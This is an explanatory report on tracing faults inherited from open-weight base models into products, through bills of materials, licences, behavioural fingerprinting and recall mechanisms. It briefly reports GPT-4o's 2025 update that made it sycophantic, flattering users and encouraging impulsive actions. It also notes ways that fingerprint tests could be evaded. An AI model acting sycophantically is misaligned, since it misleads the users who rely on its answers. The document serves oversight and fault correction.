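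Finding a faulty parent model in a product's bill of materials doesn't prove that the product has inherited the fault. Fine-tuning can make the fault much rarer, as it did in the Malay versions of Whisper, and a product maker's filter might catch most of what remains. A match therefore only identifies which products to test.

A developer's advisory about a model should therefore list the affected versions, the inputs that trigger the fault, the settings to use and how often the original weights fail. Each maker whose bill of materials names an affected version could then run those inputs through its own product. Because a few clean runs prove little, a maker that answers "not affected" should also publish the number of runs and the number of failures.

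Suppose the software firm instead pays a cloud company to run M-8B. The firm never has the weights, so it can't calculate a hash, and under both the general list and the G7 one, it should mark the value as unknown. The cloud company might also switch to a quantized version to save money. If it did so in March without telling anyone, the firm's February bill of materials would then be wrong, and an investigator looking into a bad letter from April would test the wrong model.

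CISA acknowledges that frequent changes make bills of materials harder to use for online services. Sending a new document after each change could overwhelm everyone involved, so CISA suggests letting customers automatically request a snapshot of the current list instead. For a model, the cloud company could report the exact version with every answer, and the firm could store that information with the letter. The hospital would then know which version generated each letter, provided the cloud company reported it honestly.

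Even for a product that runs its own model, an investigator needs the bill of materials for the version that was in use at the time. CISA expects a new one for every version of the software, so a hospital has to keep the old ones if it wants to look into a letter from last year.

### Who can search the lists

A hospital with bills of materials for all its software could search them within minutes of an advisory. An outside investigator would have a much harder time finding every product that contains M-8B, because makers don't have to publish their lists. CISA wants the lists to promptly reach those who need them but allows makers to restrict access. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires an SBOM in a product's technical documentation but doesn't require makers to publish it.

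Makers have commercial reasons for secrecy. A firm that charges a high price for its "proprietary medical AI" may not want customers to learn that the product is a fine-tuned version of a free model. Friedman and Leiserson suggest a compromise that governments and large customers could adopt now, before anyone agrees on a standard list. Makers would have to know what is in their products and answer questions about it, but wouldn't have to hand over the full list.

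The payment card industry's security standard already requires companies to keep an inventory of the third-party software in their own programs. A US law for 2023 required government contractors to certify that they don't use hardware components from three Chinese companies. A health regulator could similarly ask every maker of medical software whether its products contain M-8B or anything derived from it. The operator of an adverse-event database could ask the same when reports about several products begin to look alike.

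The weakness of this approach is that outsiders have to trust the answers. Friedman and Leiserson point to contract law and penalties for false claims, which would deter lying but do less to prevent honest mistakes. A firm that doesn't know its model's grandparent will answer "no" in good faith, so the memo also asks makers to keep track of models of unknown origin. An answer of "we don't know" to the regulator's question should count as a reason to test.

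Full lists have a similar problem. CISA's minimum elements include a digital signature, which shows who wrote the list and that nobody has altered it since. But the signature can't show that the list is complete, and CISA's document explicitly excludes methods for checking completeness.

### Licences that require a product to name its model

Some developers already require disclosure through their licences. Meta's April 2025 licence for Llama 4 requires anyone who distributes the model or a derivative, or offers a product or service that contains either, to display "Built with Llama" prominently on a related website, user interface, blog post or about page, or in the product documentation. Anyone who uses Llama or its outputs to create or improve another AI model, and then distributes that model, must also put "Llama" at the start of its name. The naming rule therefore covers models trained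 on Llama's outputs, which might have the same faults even if their weights are different.

These labels would help an investigator who already suspects Llama. They are much less precise than a bill of materials, because "Built with Llama" doesn't identify the version or the derivative. A maker can also comply by putting the label in a blog post, which doctors are unlikely to see. If someone releases a Llama derivative under a different licence, as often happens on Hugging Face, the next product maker may never learn about the labelling requirement.

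Other licences require less. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, released Kimi K2 in July 2025 under terms that require a product to display the model's name only if it has more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue. Few medical software products would reach either threshold. Many of Alibaba's Qwen models have the Apache-2.0 licence, which requires people who pass on copies to keep the copyright and attribution notices but doesn't require a product to display the model's name. A firm that runs Qwen on its own servers and sells access over the internet isn't normally passing on a copy, so it wouldn't normally have to include the notices.

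Developers often fail to meet even these modest duties. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) examined models and applications under Apache-2.0 and two similar licences. Only 4.2% of the models came with the full text of their licence. Of the applications built on models that had both the text and a copyright notice, 5.75% kept the notice. Some of the others may not have broken the licence, because an application can download a model from Hugging Face when it runs instead of including a copy. Either way, attribution notices would lead an investigator to very few of these applications.

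Jewitt and colleagues instead searched public code on GitHub for the names of about 40,000 models, then checked that the code loaded them. They found 167,959 applications, many of them small or experimental. An investigator could run the same search for M-8B and its known derivatives in an afternoon, then contact the people responsible for the applications.

Commercial products rarely have public code. A firm that builds on Llama without saying so is breaking a term of Meta's licence, but Meta can't enforce that term until someone recognises Llama inside the product.

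## Identifying an undeclared model from its behaviour

In March 2026 Cursor, an American company that sells a popular AI coding tool, launched a model called Composer 2. The announcement did not mention that Composer 2 was built on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. According to VentureBeat, a developer known as Fynn discovered this within hours by routing the tool's internet traffic through a program that displayed it. The traffic included a model identifier containing "kimi-k2p5-rl", where "rl" stands for reinforcement learning, a form of further training.

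The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) instead credits Moonshot's staff, who had examined the model. According to Vibecoded's *Cursor's Composer 2 Is Built on Kimi K2.5*, they found that Composer 2's tokenizer, which splits text into the pieces a model reads, was identical to Kimi's. A matching tokenizer is weaker evidence than the identifier, because a developer can reuse a tokenizer without reusing any weights.

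Cursor confirmed the connection, and a co-founder called the omission a mistake. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) names Kimi K2.5 as the base model and says Cursor chose it after testing candidates on coding knowledge and other measures. Moonshot said that Cursor had used the model under a commercial arrangement with Fireworks AI, which hosts models. So a product maker can have permission to use a model and still not declare it. If Kimi K2.5 tended to write insecure code, Cursor's customers could have read a warning about Kimi without realising that it applied to them.

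Fynn was also lucky, because Cursor had blocked this kind of interception for its previous model and soon blocked it for Composer 2 as well. To find the other products built on a faulty model, investigators need a method that doesn't rely on a leaked name.

### Comparing the weights

If both models' weights are public, anyone can compare them directly. Fine-tuning usually changes weights only slightly, so a derivative's weights should still be close to its parent's. The hard part is deciding how close they must be to conclude that one model was derived from the other.

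On 1 January 2026, the chief executive of the Korean company Sionic AI accused a competitor, Upstage, of deriving its Solar Open 100B model from GLM-4.5-Air, a Chinese open-weight model. Upstage was taking part in a government project that required companies to train their models from scratch. The accusation was based on a 96.8% similarity between certain weights in the two models, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*. Upstage presented its training records at a public session streamed on YouTube on 2 January, and the chief executive of Sionic AI apologised on 3 January.

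Sionic AI's *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited* explains what went wrong in the company's earlier analysis. The company had compared only the LayerNorm weights, a small set of numbers that scale the signals inside the network. It used cosine similarity, which is high when two lists of numbers point in roughly the same direction. LayerNorm weights are mostly positive and close in value, so almost any two models will score high.

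For example, the lists (0.9, 1.0, 1.1) and (1.1, 1.0, 0.9) have a cosine similarity of 0.99, even though one rises as the other falls. Correlation avoids this by subtracting each list's average before comparing the lists. For these two lists it is −1, the lowest possible value.

Sionic AI then repeated the comparison with INTELLECT-3, a known derivative of GLM, and with Phi, an unrelated Microsoft model. The table shows each pair at the layer where the two models looked most alike.

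| Pair | Relationship | Cosine similarity | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar and GLM | Disputed | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| INTELLECT-3 and GLM | Derivative and parent | About 1.0 | About 1.0 |
| Phi and GLM | Unrelated | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| Phi and Solar | Unrelated | 0.99 | 0.02 |

Checking a single unrelated model would have prevented the accusation. Sionic AI adds that the corrected figures aren't conclusive either, because LayerNorm weights make up less than 0.0002% of a model this size. Upstage's training records are better evidence.

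A similar dispute in 2025 ended less clearly. In *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025) concluded from patterns in the weights that Huawei had derived its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 14B. Huawei replied that it had trained the model from scratch on its own chips (The Decoder), but said it had drawn on other open-source code (Yicai Global, *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*). The difference between code and weights matters for tracing a fault, because a fault such as misreading decimal points is stored in the weights.

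A product can also inherit just one component of a model. The Korean government dropped Naver Cloud from the same project on 15 January 2026 because of the weights in its model's vision encoder, which turns images into numbers the language model can use, according to Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea’s Sovereign AI Project* (2026). According to The Asia Business Daily's *Naver Shocked by Elimination from National AI Project*, critics had noticed that the encoder resembled the one in Alibaba's Qwen. If an encoder like this misread scanned prescriptions, a product could inherit the fault even if nothing else in it came from Alibaba. An investigator who sent the product only text would miss the link, because text doesn't pass through the vision encoder.

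### Watermarks and fingerprints

The weights of most commercial products are private, which rules out comparing them directly with the open model's weights. A developer can prepare for this by planting a watermark before release, such as an odd answer to a secret question. A product that gives the same answer to that question probably contains the model. This method can't help with the many models that developers have already released without a watermark.

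A fingerprint relies on quirks that arise naturally during training. An investigator sends the same queries to the known model and to the product, then checks whether the answers are more alike than those of unrelated models would be. Anyone can download and study an open-weight model, so a regulator or a hospital could fingerprint it without the developer's help. The "semantic fingerprinting" of Ajibode and colleagues is a different technique that uses a model's published configuration file, so it can't be used on a closed product.

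### Agreement on the next word

*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a fingerprinting test that compares the next word two models produce. One intended use is to find the derivatives of a model after an audit has discovered a problem in that model.

The tester gives both models the same short, random texts and records the first token (a word or part of a word) that each one adds. The tester avoids texts with an obvious continuation, since almost any model would complete "To be or not to" with "be". The models' similarity is the share of texts for which both add the same token.

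No fixed share of matching answers proves that one model was derived from another. Heavy fine-tuning lowers the agreement between a derivative and its parent, while unrelated models sometimes agree by coincidence. The tester therefore also measures how often the product agrees with several control models, which are unrelated to the suspected parent but similar in purpose.

Suppose a product agrees with a model called M on 620 of 1,000 texts, and with three control models on 380, 400 and 410. The test classifies the product as derived from M if it agrees with M significantly more often than with each control. It does here, since the closest control is 21 percentage points behind M. If one control had agreed on 610 texts, the test would not have classified the product as derived from M, even though the product would still have agreed with M on 620. Sionic AI's first analysis lacked this kind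 of comparison.

Nikolić and colleagues tried the test on more than 600 models from Hugging Face. Of the models it flagged, 90% to 95% were derivatives of the suspected parent (its precision), and it identified 80% to 90% of the true derivatives (its recall).

The models had between 30 million and 4 billion parameters, whereas Kimi K2.5 has about a trillion. Nikolić and colleagues also warn that the test can miss a derivative after very heavy fine-tuning. Composer 2 might be such a case, because Cursor's own training accounted for about three quarters of the computing power used to train it. The test can also produce false matches, since two models trained on similar data may behave alike.

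Commercial chat products create another difficulty because they wrap the user's text in a template, which marks who is speaking and often adds instructions. A product given half a sentence may return a clarifying question instead of completing the sentence. The first word of the response therefore depends on the template as well as the model.

### How Stemma chooses its questions

*Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) gets around this problem with multiple-choice questions. One product may reply "B" and another "The answer is B, because...", but both have chosen the same option. The method's name comes from the study of manuscripts, in which scholars work out which copy came from which from the variants they share.

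To make a fingerprint of M, the investigator takes 3,000 questions from MMLU, a public set of four-option exam questions on many subjects. M answers each question four times. The investigator rotates the options each time so that each appears once under each letter, because some models favour a particular letter. M's final answer is the option it picks most often.

The investigator then discards every question that M answered correctly. Any capable model will answer that Paris is the capital of France, so sharing that answer doesn't show that two models are related. A shared wrong answer is stronger evidence, just as identical mistakes are stronger evidence that one student copied from another.

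A wrong answer also has to be stable, robust and specific to M. It is stable if M picks it in at least three of the four rounds. It is robust if M gives it a much higher probability than the next best option, because fine-tuning could easily reverse a small difference. Stemma measures the difference in log probability between the two options and averages it over the four rounds. The average must not be negative, and answers with larger averages rank higher.

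A wrong answer is specific if unrelated models rarely give it. Many wrong answers aren't specific, because a question can be ambiguous, contain an error or include a very tempting wrong option. Stemma therefore asks an unrelated "background" model each question, by default a small version of Microsoft's Phi, and drops the question if that model picks M's wrong answer at least half the time.

Stemma ranks the remaining questions by robustness and specificity, with robustness counting twice as much, and keeps the top 40. Measuring robustness requires M's internal probabilities, which anyone can get by running the open weights, but the product only has to return text.

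The investigator asks the product these 40 questions in all four rotations and calculates an alignment score:

A = (answers that match M's wrong answer) / (40 × 4)

A product that matches M in 128 of the 160 answers scores 0.8. A refusal or a reply without a recognisable choice counts as a mismatch.

Zhang and colleagues use Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B to show the effect of choosing questions carefully. On 40 random questions, the instruction-tuned version (trained to follow requests) matched the original's answer 32 times, and a separately trained Qwen model matched it 21 times. On the 40 questions that Stemma selected, the counts were 39 and 10.

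### How accurate Stemma is

Zhang and colleagues tested Stemma on 56 public models in seven groups of eight. Each group contains a base model, its instruction-tuned version and six other derivatives, such as fine-tuned, quantized and merged models. Three of the groups are based on different Qwen models, which makes the test harder because those models have similar designs and training. Zhang and colleagues fingerprinted the base and instruction-tuned models in every group, 14 in all, and compared each with the 55 other models. Of the resulting 770 pairs, 98 were related.

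Stemma's AUC (area under the ROC curve) on these pairs was 0.967. This is the probability that a randomly chosen related pair scores higher than a randomly chosen unrelated pair, with ties counting as half. Guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect test would give 1.

AUC covers every possible cut-off, including lax ones that would flag half of all unrelated products. An investigator about to name a company needs a strict cut-off. With a cut-off that wrongly flagged no more than 1% of unrelated pairs, Stemma detected 86 of the 98 related pairs (87.8%).

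Most of this accuracy comes from the choice of questions.

| The 40 questions | AUC | Related pairs detected at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.751 | 14.3% |
| Random, from those M answered wrongly | 0.844 | 43.9% |
| Random, from those that also passed the other filters | 0.948 | 67.4% |
| The highest-ranked | 0.967 | 87.8% |

In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues changed how the models ran but not their weights. They gave each of the seven instruction-tuned models 11 alternative set-ups. These changed the standing instructions, assigned a persona such as a teacher or Stephen Hawking, had the model reason step by step, supplied retrieved documents or changed the randomness settings. Adding the 14 original models gave 91 deployed instances and 1,260 pairs, of which 168 were related. The AUC was 0.995, and Stemma detected 93.5% of related pairs at a 1% false-positive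 rate.

The second result is better partly because the task was easier. Every related pair either had identical weights or consisted of a base model and its own developer's instruction-tuned version. The 93.5% is therefore most relevant to a firm that writes its own instructions for a model but doesn't retrain it. The 87.8% is a better guide for a firm that fine-tunes the model on medical notes. Neither experiment included a commercial product.

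Zhang and colleagues also ran four older methods, including Model Provenance Testing, on the same models.

| Test | Stemma: AUC | Stemma: detected at 1% false positives | Model Provenance Testing: AUC | Model Provenance Testing: detected at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat models with their usual templates | 0.967 | 87.8% | 0.556 | 19.4% |
| All models without templates | 0.965 | 89.8% | 0.988 | 81.6% |
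| Varied set-ups | 0.995 | 93.5% | 0.570 | 22.6% |

Without templates, the older method has the higher AUC, but Stemma detects more related pairs at the strict cut-off. With templates, the older method is barely better than guessing. The evaluation is somewhat unfair to the older method because Zhang and colleagues scored each pair only by how often the two models agreed on the next word, and left out the comparison with control models, which is central to the original test.

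Stemma's false-positive rate is also less certain than it looks. Zhang and colleagues set the strict cut-off using the scores of the same pairs they tested, whereas an investigator would have to set it before testing a new product. Also, 1% of 672 unrelated pairs is only six or seven pairs, so the rate for other products could easily be twice as high.

The test takes little computing time. Making a fingerprint took about four and a half minutes on one graphics processor, and checking a model against it took 38 seconds.

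### When most matches are wrong

Suppose a regulator tests 1,000 products for a model, M, using a method that detects 93.5% of the products that contain M and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Most of the matches could still be wrong if few of the products contain M.

If 50 of the products contain M, the test flags about 47 of them. It also wrongly flags about 10 of the other 950, so 83% of the matches are correct. If only 5 products contain M, the test finds all or nearly all of them but still wrongly flags about 10 others. Only 32% of the matches are then correct, so a regulator that published the list would wrongly name two of every three firms on it.

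| Products tested | Contain M | Correct matches | False alarms | Matches that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50 | about 47 | about 10 | 83% |
| 1,000 | 5 | about 5 | about 10 | 32% |
| 20 with similar fault reports | 10 | about 9 | 0.1 on average | 99% |

The test works better if the regulator first looks for products with similar adverse-event reports and tests only those, as in the last row. If half of 20 such products contain M, almost every match is correct. The 90% to 95% precision that Nikolić and colleagues measured also depends on how common derivatives were among the models they tested, and would be lower if derivatives were rarer.

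Detecting more of the true users would hardly help in the second row, because two thirds of the matches would still be wrong even if the test caught all 5. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% would raise the share of correct matches from 32% to about 82%. But confirming a rate that low would take many more than 1,092 unrelated pairs, because a test with that rate should give only about one false alarm in 1,092.

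The risk of a false match also grows with the number of models an investigator tries. Someone who doesn't know what is inside a product might compare it with 50 popular base models. If each comparison has a 1% chance of a false match and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is about 40%.

False alarms matter much less if the investigator only wants to pool reports. In the earlier example of 40 products built on M, with ten adverse-event reports each, the proportional reporting ratio was 5 when every report could be linked to M. If those 40 were among 1,000 products, fingerprinting would group about 37 of the 40 with about 10 unrelated products, and the ratio would fall to about 4.1, still well above the threshold of 2. An analyst could therefore use fingerprints to find a signal in a database that doesn't record base models, without accusing any particular firm.

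Zhang and colleagues warn against making an accusation based on Stemma's score alone. They recommend checking the score against documentation, licences and development records, which is how Upstage cleared itself. An investigator could start by asking the firm what its product runs on, as journalists did with Chai.

### What fingerprints can miss

Both tests assume that the product maker isn't trying to defeat them. Nikolić and colleagues leave deliberate evasion to future work. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a firm could weaken the test if it knew where the questions came from, and they suggest using several sources or keeping the questions private. A clean result is therefore weak evidence when the firm has a reason to hide its base model, even if the test is highly accurate on public models, whose makers had no reason to interfere.

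Matches are harder to interpret when a product uses a merged model. The product might match both parent models weakly, or match one strongly when the fault came from the other. Stemma's benchmark includes only one merged model in each group, which is too few to show how reliable the method is for them.

Distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs, can hide the source of a fault. Stemma's benchmark counts a distilled model as related to the model that supplied its weights, and ignores the "teacher" whose outputs it learned from. One model in the benchmark started from Mistral's weights and learned from a DeepSeek model's outputs, and it is in the Mistral group. If it had picked up a fault from DeepSeek, a match with Mistral would send investigators to the wrong developer. A speech recogniser trained on Whisper's transcripts could mislead them in the same way.

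Some products can't be tested this way. A program that turns medical notes into discharge letters may have no place to type a question, and if someone pasted in an exam question as a note, the program might write a letter about it. The product maker or its cloud host could send the questions directly to the model, but a firm willing to do that could name the model instead.

A product's terms of service may forbid automated queries or reverse engineering, and the firm could close the account of anyone it caught. Stemma needs 160 answers for the comparison, plus several hundred more to find a question format that works. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, Model Provenance Testing used 5,000 prompts, which would be harder to send without breaching a usage limit. A hospital could avoid the problem by writing a right to test into its purchase contract. An outside researcher without a contract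 would depend on the firm's goodwill or legal protection for research.

As with a match in a bill of materials, a correct fingerprint match doesn't show that the product has M's fault. A product can also have the fault without matching M. Stemma's benchmark treats the 7-billion and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen-2.5 as unrelated because neither is derived from the other, but Alibaba could have trained both on the same faulty data. A product built on the larger version could then have the fault without matching a fingerprint of the smaller one.

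If investigators already know which inputs trigger a common fault, they can skip the fingerprint and run those inputs on every product they can reach. Fingerprints are more useful for rare faults. If a fault affects one letter in 100,000, investigators would need about 300,000 runs per product for a 95% chance of seeing it. It is much quicker to identify the products that contain M with a few hundred questions and ask their makers to search their logs.

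## What a recall can and cannot do for released weights

Once investigators know which products contain a faulty model, somebody has to fix those products. For medical devices and cars, that usually means a recall. A recall works best when the company knows who has its product, but the developer of an open-weight model usually doesn't know who has the model.

### How a medical-device recall works

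Suppose the discharge-letter program counts as a medical device, and the firm that makes it finds that version 3.2 sometimes writes 50 mg where the notes have 5.0 mg. FDA's *Recalls, Corrections and Removals (Devices)* describes what would happen next.

The firm normally decides for itself whether to recall its product. If it thinks the product breaks the law, it must notify the FDA immediately, but it can start the recall before the agency has reviewed its plans. When it starts a correction that reduces a risk to health, it must also report the correction within 10 working days. If the firm refused to act on a serious danger, the FDA could order it to stop distributing the program and to tell hospitals to stop using it, and could later require a recall. The FDA has rarely needed to do this.

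The FDA then evaluates the health hazard. It considers whether the product has already hurt anyone, which patients are most at risk, how serious the harm could be, and how likely it is. The result determines the recall's class.

| Class | Risk | Possible fault in the letter program |
|---|---|---|
| I | Reasonable probability of serious harm or death | Tenfold overdoses of a blood thinner |
| II | Temporary or reversible harm, or a remote chance of serious harm | Missing advice to take a painkiller with food |
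| III | Harm unlikely | A misspelt ward name |

The firm can carry out the recall as a removal or a correction. In a removal, the device leaves the place where people use it, as when a hospital sends a pump back for repair. In a correction, the firm repairs, adjusts or relabels the device on site. A software update is a correction, so the hospital could keep using the same computers.

The firm also needs a strategy that sets whether the recall should stop at wholesalers, continue to retailers or reach every user. The firm writes to its direct customers, and those who have passed the product on must tell their own customers where necessary. According to *Recall communications*, in the US government's online copy of its regulations (eCFR), the notice should identify the exact product, explain the hazard, give instructions and provide an easy way to reply.

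The firm then carries out effectiveness checks, contacting customers to confirm that they received the notice and acted on it. The level of the check determines how many customers it contacts. A firm with 200 hospital customers would contact all of them at level A, between 20 and 200 at level B, 20 at level C, four at level D and none at level E. The firm also sends the FDA status reports, usually every two to four weeks, with the number of customers who replied and the number of products corrected.

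The FDA terminates a recall when the firm has made all reasonable efforts to remove or correct the product and can reasonably be assumed to have succeeded. Some faulty devices can therefore remain in use after a recall is terminated.

### Device identifiers and tracking

A recall notice is only useful if a hospital can tell whether it has the affected version. eCFR's *Unique Device Identification* sets out the US labeling system for this. A unique device identifier consists of a device identifier, which gives the company and the specific version or model, and a production identifier, which can add the lot, serial number, or manufacturing or expiry date. For software, a lot can be a single version.

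Three of the rules would help with AI models. A company that changes a device enough to create a new version must give it a new device identifier. A company that relabels someone else's device must also assign a new identifier and keep a record that connects the new identifier to the old one. If a company discontinues a device, nobody may reassign its identifier to a different device.

The volunteer who quantized the base model in the discharge-letter example has no similar duty. They can upload the smaller version under any name, without naming the original.

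The FDA can also order manufacturers of some high-risk devices to track each one to the patient who has it. eCFR's *Medical Device Tracking Requirements* limits these orders to devices in the FDA's two higher-risk classes. The device must also be reasonably likely to cause serious harm if it fails, stay in the body for more than a year, or support life outside a hospital or similar facility.

If the FDA asks where a tracked device is, the manufacturer must answer within three working days if the device hasn't yet reached a patient, and generally within 10 if it has. To make this possible, each distributor must promptly tell the manufacturer what it received, when and from whom. The manufacturer must audit its records every six months for the first three years and then at least once a year. It can hire another company to do the tracking but can't transfer the legal responsibility by contract.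 If it closes down, it must give its records to the FDA.

Tracking has limits even for implants, because patients can refuse to release their names. Tracking open-weight models would require everyone who passed on a copy to report back to the developer. A large company might comply, but an anonymous uploader probably wouldn't. Many people also download open models partly because they don't want to register with anyone. Tracking would be easier to justify for products such as the letter program, since a firm already knows which hospitals pay for its software.

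### Recalls of AI-enabled devices

Manufacturers already recall medical devices that contain AI. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 such devices to the FDA's recall records in November 2024. They found 182 recalls affecting 60 (6.3%) of the devices.

| Cause given by the manufacturer | Recalls | Units affected |
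|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic or measurement errors | 109 | 935,063 |
| Delay or loss of function | 44 | 755,647 |
| Physical hazards | 14 | 8,192 |
| Biochemical hazards | 13 | 76,257 |

About 43% of the recalls came within a year of the device's clearance, roughly double the rate reported for all devices cleared through the same FDA process, 510(k). That process doesn't require companies to test a device on patients first. Recalled devices with no reported clinical validation averaged 3.4 recalls each, compared with 1.9 for those tested on existing data and 2.0 for those tested in a prospective trial, which follows new patients.

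At the end of the study, 108 of the 182 recalls (59.3%) were still unresolved, 20 of them after more than three years. These manufacturers knew what they had sold and had a regulator asking for progress reports, so the developer of an open-weight model should expect a correction to take years too.

Lee and colleagues counted each pairing of a recall and a device, so their recall count overstates the number of separate faults. One fault in software shared by ten devices could count ten times. They also left out software updates that manufacturers didn't label as recalls, so they may have missed many AI faults fixed that way.

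Ren and colleagues studied a slightly different group of devices and found that manufacturers had recalled a smaller share, 4.8%, after a median of 458 days. Neither study gives the number of recalls caused by a model that several manufacturers shared.

### Takata's airbags

The closest precedent for a shared fault is the recall of airbags made by Takata, a Japanese parts supplier. Takata sold inflators, the parts that fill an airbag with gas, to many vehicle makers. Some of these inflators can explode in a crash. By February 2026 they had killed 28 people in the United States and reportedly injured at least 400, according to a *Consumer Alert* from NHTSA, the US vehicle safety regulator.

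When a faulty part is in several companies' vehicles, US rules require the part maker and every affected vehicle maker to report the defect, according to CustomsMobile's copy of the regulation. The vehicle makers must then recall and repair their own vehicles, as NHTSA explained in a letter about a hypothetical faulty fan. If the same rules applied to an open-weight model, the developer would report the fault, and each product maker would notify its customers and correct its product.

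The division also protected car owners when Takata went bankrupt in 2017, because the vehicle makers still had to do the repairs. Small developers and volunteers who release models can disappear much more easily than a car-parts company.

The Takata air bag recalls began in 2008, according to Michigan Public's *New Stellantis "do not drive" recall makes clear Takata air bags are* (2026), and moved slowly. The table combines figures from Cars.com's *Takata Recall Update*, Insurance Journal's *Only a Third of U.S. Vehicles with Defective Takata Air Bags Repaired* (2017) and NHTSA's *State of Takata Air Bag Recalls* (2021).

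| Date | Airbags or inflators under recall | Repaired or accounted for |
|---|---|---|
| October 2015 | 23.4 million | 22.5% |
| September 2017 | 43 million | about 42% |
| January 2021 | about 67 million | about 75% |

The percentage rose even as the recall grew, so the vehicle makers did far more repairs than you would guess from the percentages alone. But Carfax, a company that sells vehicle histories, estimated that more than 5 million vehicles on US roads still had defective Takata airbags in February 2026, according to its press release in Digital Dealer (*CARFAX*, 2026).

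In *Update on the State of the Takata Airbag Recalls*, Buretta (2020), the independent monitor of the recalls, explains why the last repairs are the hardest. In similar campaigns for older cars, repairs typically levelled off at about 60%. By then, the registration records had the wrong owner details for about half of the unrepaired vehicles. Among unrepaired older vehicles, 20% to 30% of the ownership records changed within a year.

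Owners who did get the notice often found the repair inconvenient. Half of those surveyed would travel no more than ten miles to a dealer, and 38% would wait no more than two hours. When canvassers visited owners at home, 85% of those they spoke to booked a repair. Where a mechanic could come to the owner, 75% of the repairs that followed these visits were done that way.

The sender of a recall letter also mattered. When state motor-vehicle departments sent letters with their own logos, the rate of new repairs rose by an average of 219%, according to NHTSA's 2021 summary. Many owners had distrusted or ignored the vehicle makers' letters. The comparison wasn't a controlled experiment, but repairs in Arkansas and Ohio rose well above those in similar states that hadn't sent letters.

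An inherited fault in a model would in some ways be easier to correct than a faulty car part, because one corrected file can go to everyone who needs it. Nobody has to manufacture 67 million replacement parts or drive to a dealer. Finding the affected products would be harder. Vehicles have identification numbers and registered owners, and an owner can check for recalls by entering a licence plate on NHTSA's website. A model developer could build a similar page for file hashes, but someone running a modified copy would get no match.

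### Taking the steps over to weights

| Recall step | Medical device | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | The manufacturer, or the FDA in rare cases | The developer for its own release, and each product maker for its product |
| Assess the hazard | Based on the device's intended use | Different for every product |
| Identify affected versions | Device identifier, lot or serial number | Version and hash, plus known derivatives |
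| Notify | Direct customers, who tell their own | Model page, derivative uploaders and known product makers |
| Correct or remove | At the hospital or factory | In each product |
| Check effectiveness | A set share of customers | No complete customer list to sample |
| Terminate | After all reasonable efforts | No agreed standard |

A developer would find the hazard evaluation particularly difficult. A model that misplaces decimal points might justify a Class I recall in a program that writes drug doses, but no recall in one that writes bedtime stories. The developer could publish the fault's rate and the inputs that trigger it, but only the product makers can say how much harm the fault would do in their products.

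The depth of a recall also has a rough equivalent, with the accounts that convert popular models into other formats as wholesalers, product makers as retailers and hospitals as users. A developer should contact the most popular conversion accounts first, since so many downloads go through them. It could also post a notice on the page of every tagged derivative.

To check whether the recall worked, the developer could compare downloads of the old and corrected versions. If the old version still had 40% of downloads a month later, the warning hadn't worked. But a low share wouldn't show that products had switched, because a product maker that downloaded the faulty model a year ago may still be using it without downloading it again. The developer could get better evidence by testing a sample of the products it can reach with inputs that trigger the fault.

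### GPT-4o and gpt-oss

OpenAI's closed and open-weight releases show the difference. In April 2025 an update made GPT-4o, the closed model behind ChatGPT, sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the timeline.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday something was clearly wrong, and late that night the company changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives with every conversation. This quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday OpenAI began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT's users didn't have to install anything or know about the fault.

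*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released later in 2025 and that had more than 3 million monthly downloads from Hugging Face. OpenAI could not have reversed that release, because it could stop offering the file but there is no reliable way to stop people from using and sharing the copies they already have. The comparison concerns what OpenAI could do about a fault, and the paper doesn't claim that gpt-oss needed a recall.

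The same independence also protects people who run their own copies from new faults. A firm with downloaded weights wouldn't have received the sycophantic update unless it had chosen to install it, whereas ChatGPT's users got it automatically, as quickly as they would have got a fix.

OpenAI first made a quick change around the model and then replaced the model itself. This order is also useful for open models. A product maker could add a filter on the day it receives a warning, then install corrected weights after testing them.

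### The measures available

A developer, a hosting platform and the firms that use a model can each do part of what a recall does.

| Measure | Who can take it | What it changes | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delist the model | Developer or hosting platform | New downloads from that page | Existing copies and other pages |
| Put a warning on the model page | Developer or hosting platform | What visitors know | Firms that don't return to the page |
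| Release a corrected version | Developer | The weights available to new users | Products and derivatives built on the old weights |
| Switch a hosted service to the corrected version | Cloud provider | Every product that uses the service | Copies on other machines |
| Add a filter | Product maker | One product's output | The fault in the weights |

Switching the model behind a hosted service is the closest equivalent to OpenAI's rollback. If 200 firms pay the same cloud company to run M-8B, the invented base model behind the letter program, the company could correct all 200 products in a day. OpenAI's 2023 update to its hosted version of Whisper reached the users of that service, but it wouldn't have changed anyone's downloaded copy. A switch can introduce new faults, so the cloud company should tell customers beforehand and give them time to test, unless the old fault is too dangerous to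 leave in place that long.

A filter can work well when the fault is narrow. The letter program could compare every dose with the patient's prescription and hold back any letter where the two differ. This wouldn't require access to the training data or changes to the weights. But a filter designed for wrong doses won't catch an invented allergy. Casper and colleagues also point out that people who run an open-weight model can easily disable any safety tool outside the model. That is a serious problem if the fault is that the model helps people write malware, though it matters little if a medical firm wants its filter to work.

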